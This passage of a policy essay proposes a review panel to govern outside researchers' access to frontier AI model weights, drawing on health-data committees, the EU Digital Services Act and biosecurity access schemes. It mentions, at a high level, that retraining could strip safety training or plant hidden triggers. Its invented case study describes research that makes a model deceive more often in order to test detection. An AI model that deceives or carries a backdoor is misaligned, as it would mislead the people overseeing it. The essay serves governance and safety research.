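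Both kinds of request also need an institution that takes responsibility for its staff. A laboratory with a copy of a frontier model could have the same trouble with students and temporary staff as the hospitals in the UK Biobank breach. The developer could hold the laboratory's institution responsible, but a ban or a lawsuit would not get the weights back.

A request for weights can also be a request for health data, because the weights of a model trained on patients' records may retain some of what was in them. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee warned of this risk and wanted a faster review of it. The committee also proposed outside research on re-identification that would take account of the next generation of AI models and test protections such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record affects a result. Unless a rule like NIH's already forbids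 sharing a medical model, a committee reviewing a request for its weights would need to know whose records went into the model and what those people had agreed to.

### Researchers the company does not choose

EU law partly removes companies' choice over whether to share data with researchers. The Digital Services Act sets stricter rules for online platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people, visit each month. Article 40 requires these very large services to give researchers access to data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk on how this works by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS.

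Researchers apply to the platforms for public data under Article 40(12). The platforms run very different processes and do not always respond well. Requests for non-public data under Article 40(4) are decided by a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that enforces the Act in each EU country. The coordinator in the researcher's country helps to develop and vet the application, and the coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. For most of the platforms, that country is Ireland.

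The conditions resemble those for health data, with some additions. According to Weller, applicants must work at an academic institution, have no commercial interests in the research, and meet recognised standards for information security. They also need a data management plan and a privacy risk assessment. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or children, and the data must not be available by other means. Researchers comparing several platforms must apply separately for each. Researchers from outside the EU can apply.

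By 16 September 2026 the coordinators had approved no requests for non-public data. They examined applications closely, often over several rounds, before considering approval. This is a poor first result, but it does not show whether the coordinators were being careful with an unfamiliar power or had set conditions that were too strict.

Companies also keep some influence after they lose the power to decide who gets access. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the detailed rules under it define "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by reading the word narrowly, as ready-made sets of anonymous totals. Researchers have to guess what else a platform holds. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller found these superficial.

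The scheme now covers at least one major AI service, ChatGPT, which the European Commission added to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT had to count as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services. A researcher could try to argue that "data" includes ChatGPT's weights, but OpenAI, which runs the service, would have good reason to dispute that. The researcher would also have to tie the work to a systemic risk, which may be easier for a study of election misinformation than for one of how a model represents facts internally.

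## Which committee features would suit a panel for model weights

In practice, researchers who want the weights of a private frontier model can apply only to its developer. Several groups have proposed or set up parts of a wider access system, mostly for AI models used in biology, where the fear is that someone could use them to design a dangerous pathogen.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The idea of supervised access dates back to at least 2023, when *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* suggested giving outside researchers the minimum access their study requires. Harrington and Vermeulen, in *External Researcher Access to Closed Foundation Models*, complained that companies often favoured researchers whose work matched the companies' priorities. By May 2026 there was still no shared system. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for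 Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for a British defence think tank that Google supported, found that access decisions "remain ad hoc".

The closest thing to a working panel grew out of a Microsoft study that used AI to redesign toxic proteins such as ricin. Some of the new versions got past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and publishing all the data and code could have helped someone repeat this. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers who want this material apply to a biosecurity nonprofit, IBBIS, and state who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the requests, and approved applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The scheme also has provisions for releasing material once the danger has passed and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS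 cannot continue.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts biological models into four levels of risk. At the highest level, only researchers with a specific project that requires the model could get the full model, including its weights. Someone would check their funding documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. Researchers would need only a good reason to use the same model through an API, where the host can monitor what they do. The paper's publisher, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), plans to work with partners on a platform that demonstrates the approach.

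*Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows from banks' anti-money-laundering rules. Researchers would apply through their own institution, which would vouch for them. The host would then look for use that doesn't fit the declared purpose, such as someone who claimed to study mitochondria generating sequences that resemble a virus.

The US government's AI Forge programme funds university research on interpretability, control and robustness. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains that a Governing Council selects the projects. Each university may submit one proposal per round, and must include a signed letter of endorsement. The first round provides frontier models through the cloud, so universities do not run the models themselves. The site listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

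| Scheme | What it controls | Who decides | What it shares with health committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and IBBIS | Data and code on redesigned toxins | A committee of biosecurity experts | Outside review, signed agreements |
| Carter and Butchello | Biological AI models | The developer or a hosting platform | Transparent criteria, project checks |
| Feldman and colleagues | Biological AI tools that a host runs | The researcher's institution, then the host | Institutional sign-off, monitoring, sanctions |
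| AI Forge | Funding and cloud access | A Governing Council | Institutional sign-off, selection by a committee |
| Hurel and colleagues | Evaluators' access to private frontier models | Developer and evaluator, by contract | Vetting, logging, time limits |

Most of this borrowing concerns checks on applicants and supervision of users. Microsoft's scheme has an outside committee, but the company's account doesn't mention lay members or published reasons.

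The proposals also differ on whether researchers may download a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let credentialed researchers download some restricted models, whereas *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) would forbid the export of weights trained on highly hazardous biological data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would not allow public download of frontier weights but would offer "structured access" to vetted organisations. A ban on export seems right for a frontier model, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The rest of this section therefore assumes that researchers work on a secure platform and take away only their results.

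The judgments below are inferences from the health cases, not findings from a trial of a panel for model weights. They warrant some caution because, as Inoue and Viberg Johansson point out, the principles of access review are less developed than those of ethics review even for health data.

### Who would sit on the panel

NHS England can fill AGD's independent seats by open advertisement because Britain has plenty of doctors, statisticians and lawyers who do not work for it. Experts on frontier models with no ties to a developer are much scarcer, so a panel for model weights would have to adapt the practice of openly recruiting an independent majority. It could bar developers' current employees and shareholders but accept people who used to work at a developer or have friends there, provided they declare it. It could also fill most seats from neighbouring fields, such as computer security,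 biosafety and research ethics, and keep two or three for AI specialists.

Someone also has to pay the panel's members. NHS England pays its own advisers, which is tolerable in a public body that answers to Parliament but would look worse in a company. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run its programme permanently, so IBBIS doesn't have to ask for money each year. Several developers could endow a joint panel, and then no single company would control its budget or choose its members.

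METADAC's nonvoting observers, staff of the data holder who inform the committee but cannot outvote it, would suit a panel for model weights without change. Such staff know things that outsiders cannot look up. This is even more true of a developer's staff, who may be the only people who know how the company trained the model and which safeguards the research version lacks. AGD makes the holder's officers full members, which would suit weights less well because the research may be about those officers' own product. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., 2026) lists two precautions from other industries, appointing a liaison and separating duties. A panel could apply both by having one named employee, chosen from outside the team that built the model, brief its members.

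Lay members of a health committee bring the view of patients or volunteers. A model has no equivalent group, so lay members of its panel would need to bring the view of the general public instead. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* gives a reason to include them, arguing that treating access to frontier AI as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington with little say.

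Lay members could ask who profits from a study, what would happen if the platform failed, and whether the public summary is honest. They would need briefings like METADAC's. Giving them two of nine seats would be a reasonable start, since there is little evidence that lay members change decisions.

### How far the panel could bind the company

AGD's advice isn't binding, but it has some force because NHS England is a public body with legal duties and people in Parliament read the minutes. A company could ignore a panel's advice without anyone noticing. A panel for model weights would therefore need a stronger power than AGD has, under a contract that requires the developer to follow the panel's advice or answer it publicly.

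The contract could bar the developer from granting any request the panel had refused. It could let the developer turn down a request the panel supported, but require it to publish its reason within a month and state whether that reason was security or commercial secrecy. The panel could then report whether it had seen evidence for the reason. The rule on refusals would stop a developer from admitting friendly researchers with weak proposals, and having to publish a reason would make it harder to exclude researchers who are critical of the company.

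### What applicants would have to show

dbGaP can rely on a university's signature because the university employs the researcher, can discipline them and may lose its own access. The same is true when a university team studies a model, so a panel for model weights can use institutional sign-off unchanged. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biological questions, recommends a similar check before scientists see some restricted material, and says that nobody has yet introduced such verification systematically for AI biosecurity.

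People without a large institution behind them find it harder to get sign-off. Carter and Butchello warn that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded organisations over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Feldman and colleagues propose letting an institution sponsor an outside researcher and take responsibility for them. That could also help small nonprofits that study AI safety.

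Fixed published criteria would need more adaptation. They work at dbGaP because they are based on participants' consent, and model weights come with no such consent. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, wants to define "clear, objective criteria" in advance for access to its own biological AI system, so that responsible users anywhere in the world can qualify. A weights panel could do the same after a public consultation, and revise the criteria each year as models change. If the developer alone wrote the criteria, it could use them to exclude awkward questions in advance.

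The criteria should cover whether the study needs the weights at all. Research on a model's internal workings usually does, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) finds closed models generally unsuitable for such research. A study of the model's answers can often use an API instead.

The criteria should also distinguish between reading the weights and changing them. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Someone who can read the weights might steal them or expose them by accident. Being able to change them might also let that person remove the model's safety training or plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. The criteria should not list favoured topics. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2025) warns that choosing researchers by priority area may exclude useful work that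 nobody foresaw.

Precedents save NHS England time because many requests are alike. They would not help a weights panel at first, since its requests would often involve different models and methods. Access tiers written in advance could save some of that time. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) describes the tiers at NIH's All of Us programme, which has more than 750,000 participants. The programme gives aggregate data to people who accept its terms online, but requires ethics training, proof of affiliation and a signed agreement for individual records. A developer's staff could similarly approve read-only work on an older model and send every request for an unreleased model to the panel.

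### Records, deadlines and appeals

AGD can publish detailed minutes because describing a study does not reveal anyone's medical records. A discussion of weights can itself be sensitive, for example when members explain how an applicant might smuggle files past the output check. The panel could therefore publish redacted minutes and reasons for refusals, but it would have to leave more out. It could still publish each decision with the type of access, the conditions, any dissent and at least a sentence of explanation. The panel should decide what to redact, given how much Anthropic cut from METR's assessment, and could label each redaction to show whether it protects security or a commercial secret.

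Review deadlines would suit a panel for model weights without any change. They matter more for weights than for health data because a developer may replace a model within several months, while health data are usually still useful after that long. Deadlines work only if the committee has enough staff to meet them, which a panel with few cases should be able to manage. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for using restricted terms and sequences on a biological AI platform, allows up to 30 days for review.

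An appeal needs reviewers who understand the case and did not make the original decision. An internal appeal like UK Biobank's would not give a critic of the company much confidence. UT Arlington's *Appeal Process* is a better starting point. It covers research that someone could misuse, and disputes go to the university's vice president for research, who may appoint a panel of experts and consult security specialists. The vice president can deny the appeal or ask the original committee to reconsider, after which the committee's decision is final. Appeals over model weights would follow the same process, with outside experts in place of the vice president. They could send a refusal back once but could not overturn it, because wrongly granting access may do more lasting harm than wrongly refusing it.

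### Audit and sanctions

Auditing requires someone to see what users do. This was often not possible with downloaded health data, but it is easier on a secure platform, where the host can log every session. Hurel and colleagues also recommend screening the people who get access and having their logins expire automatically. For weights, the platform would need to check outputs and cap how much data can leave. The cap would help because a frontier model's weights are a very large file.

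For model weights, a separate team should monitor the logs and report only security problems and breaches of the agreement to the developer, because the logs will show unpublished work by people who may be about to criticise the company.

A panel for model weights could use the same sanctions as data access committees. They work when the offender wants access again, which is likely if only a handful of companies have frontier models. Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, so that a team banned from one platform cannot move to another. They would limit the list to defined violations, such as confirmed misrepresentation, and have a person review the evidence before anyone loses access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for offenders could lose access for all its researchers.

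### An invented request before three panels

The following request is invented, and the outcomes are guesses based on how each arrangement treats health data.

Two professors and three doctoral students ask a developer for six months' access, on a secure platform, to the weights of an unreleased model. They want to study deception. They would first record the model's internal activity to see whether it differs when the model gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly in other tests. They would then retrain copies of the model to deceive more often and check whether their method still detects the deception. Their university has signed the request.

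On the NHS-style panel, staff send the request to the advisers because it is new and contentious. The advisers ask why the team needs an unreleased model when a smaller one might be enough. The position paper *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) argues that findings transfer reliably between models of different sizes. The team replies that it needs to know whether its method works on the most capable model.

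The advisers also ask whether the developer's staff could run the experiments and send back the results. Carter and Butchello describe a US national laboratory that does this with a sensitive epidemic model, running scenarios federal agencies request and briefing them on the results. In this case, the advisers reject the idea because the company would be running a critical test of its own product. A lay member asks whether the company can delay publication.

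The advisers recommend that the developer allow the recording for six months. They do not support the retraining until the team has named everyone who will have an account and the platform can isolate and delete the altered copies. A company executive decides and could refuse everything, but the published minutes would show what the advisers had recommended.

The UK Biobank-style panel's staff check that the professors are genuine and that the project is safety research in the public interest. Because the project is novel, they refer it to a committee of the developer's directors and a few outside scientists. If the committee shared UK Biobank's preference for wide access, it would approve the recording and the retraining together, under a standard contract, and let the team choose its methods.

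A developer could lose customers if researchers showed that its next model deceives people. Directors who feared this might offer an older model or refuse the request, and the public would not see their reasons. If they approved it, staff might approve a similar request a year later without consulting the directors.

The dbGaP-style panel needs a use limitation before anyone applies. Suppose the developer has written that researchers may use the model for "safety research that does not weaken safeguards". Government reviewers compare the request with that limitation. The recording fits, but retraining a model to deceive more often probably does not, so they return the request. The team removes the retraining and gets approval within weeks. The reviewers never ask whether a smaller model would be enough. If the limitation had said only "safety research", they would probably have approved the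 whole project.

The outcomes differ most over the retraining. This is the riskiest part of the project but also one of the most useful, since a detection method that fails on a slightly altered model is of little use. The NHS-style advisers can attach conditions to the retraining because they are free to ask about anything. The dbGaP-style reviewers have to decide whether it fits wording that the developer chose before the team applied. At the UK Biobank-style panel, the result depends on whether the directors want the research to happen.

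A panel with the features proposed above would probably reach the same view as the NHS-style advisers but have more power to enforce it. It could approve the recording within 30 days and consider the retraining after two months of logs without problems. The developer could not allow the retraining sooner, and if it blocked the recording, it would have to publicly explain why.

### Objections to such a panel

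A panel may not know enough about security to tell whether a platform would keep out a skilled thief. Hurel and colleagues note that cybersecurity experts already understand many of the risks of outside access, and urge AI evaluators to work with them more closely. But even experts can disagree about risk. Before Microsoft and the DNA company Twist Bioscience published a report on the redesigned proteins, reviewers considered whether releasing it was too risky. According to the National Academies, their opinions differed widely, in line with each reviewer's own perception of risk.

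The best reply is to have an outside accreditor certify the platform, and have the panel refuse every request until the platform passes. The panel would still need a couple of security specialists to question the accreditor's findings, and could call in others for unusual cases, as UT Arlington's process allows. None of this would reliably stop a hostile government, because, as Feldman and colleagues concede, a well-resourced state could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people.

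A company may also refuse to be bound by a panel, and nothing can fully prevent this while panels are voluntary. Developers do have some reasons to agree, though. Giving outsiders more access can strain a company's staff, as Charnock and colleagues point out, and a panel would take over some of the vetting. Regulators could add pressure. Under the EU's code of practice, AI developers are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but according to the same paper, the code does not explain what that means in practice. Regulators could accept a panel's approval as evidence that access was appropriate.

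Government involvement would not guarantee independence, though. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that US government testing under agreements with developers is not independent of industry influence, and that research should cover privacy and reliable information as well as national security. A voluntary panel could at least make it embarrassing for a company to withdraw if it had a multi-year contract and the right to announce that the company had left and how many requests were waiting.

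Published decisions could also reveal dangerous research. A notice that a team had found an easy way to remove a model's safeguards might prompt others to look for it. American universities handle a similar problem with the records of their biosafety committees. Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Guidelines for Confidentiality of Records and Access Requests* sets out how outsiders can request these records and how the university redacts them.

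Delaying publication can also help. Microsoft kept its findings on redesigned toxins confidential until DNA suppliers had improved their screening. A weights panel could publish only the outcome at first, add the reasons once the developer had fixed the weakness, and review old redactions every year. In the meantime, an outside reviewer could read the full record in what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a clean room, an isolated environment for examining sensitive information. The public would still have to trust that reviewer, but would not have to rely on the company alone.

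Finally, the panel may receive too few requests to form precedents. Deciding without precedents would take little extra time, since a panel with ten requests a year can discuss each one. Inconsistency is a bigger danger, because members who see a difficult retraining request once a year may not remember how they treated the last one. Before it opened, the panel could decide a dozen invented requests and publish its reasoning, so that applicants and future members could compare real requests with them. A joint panel for several developers would also receive more real requests, but it would have to keep each company's secrets from the others.
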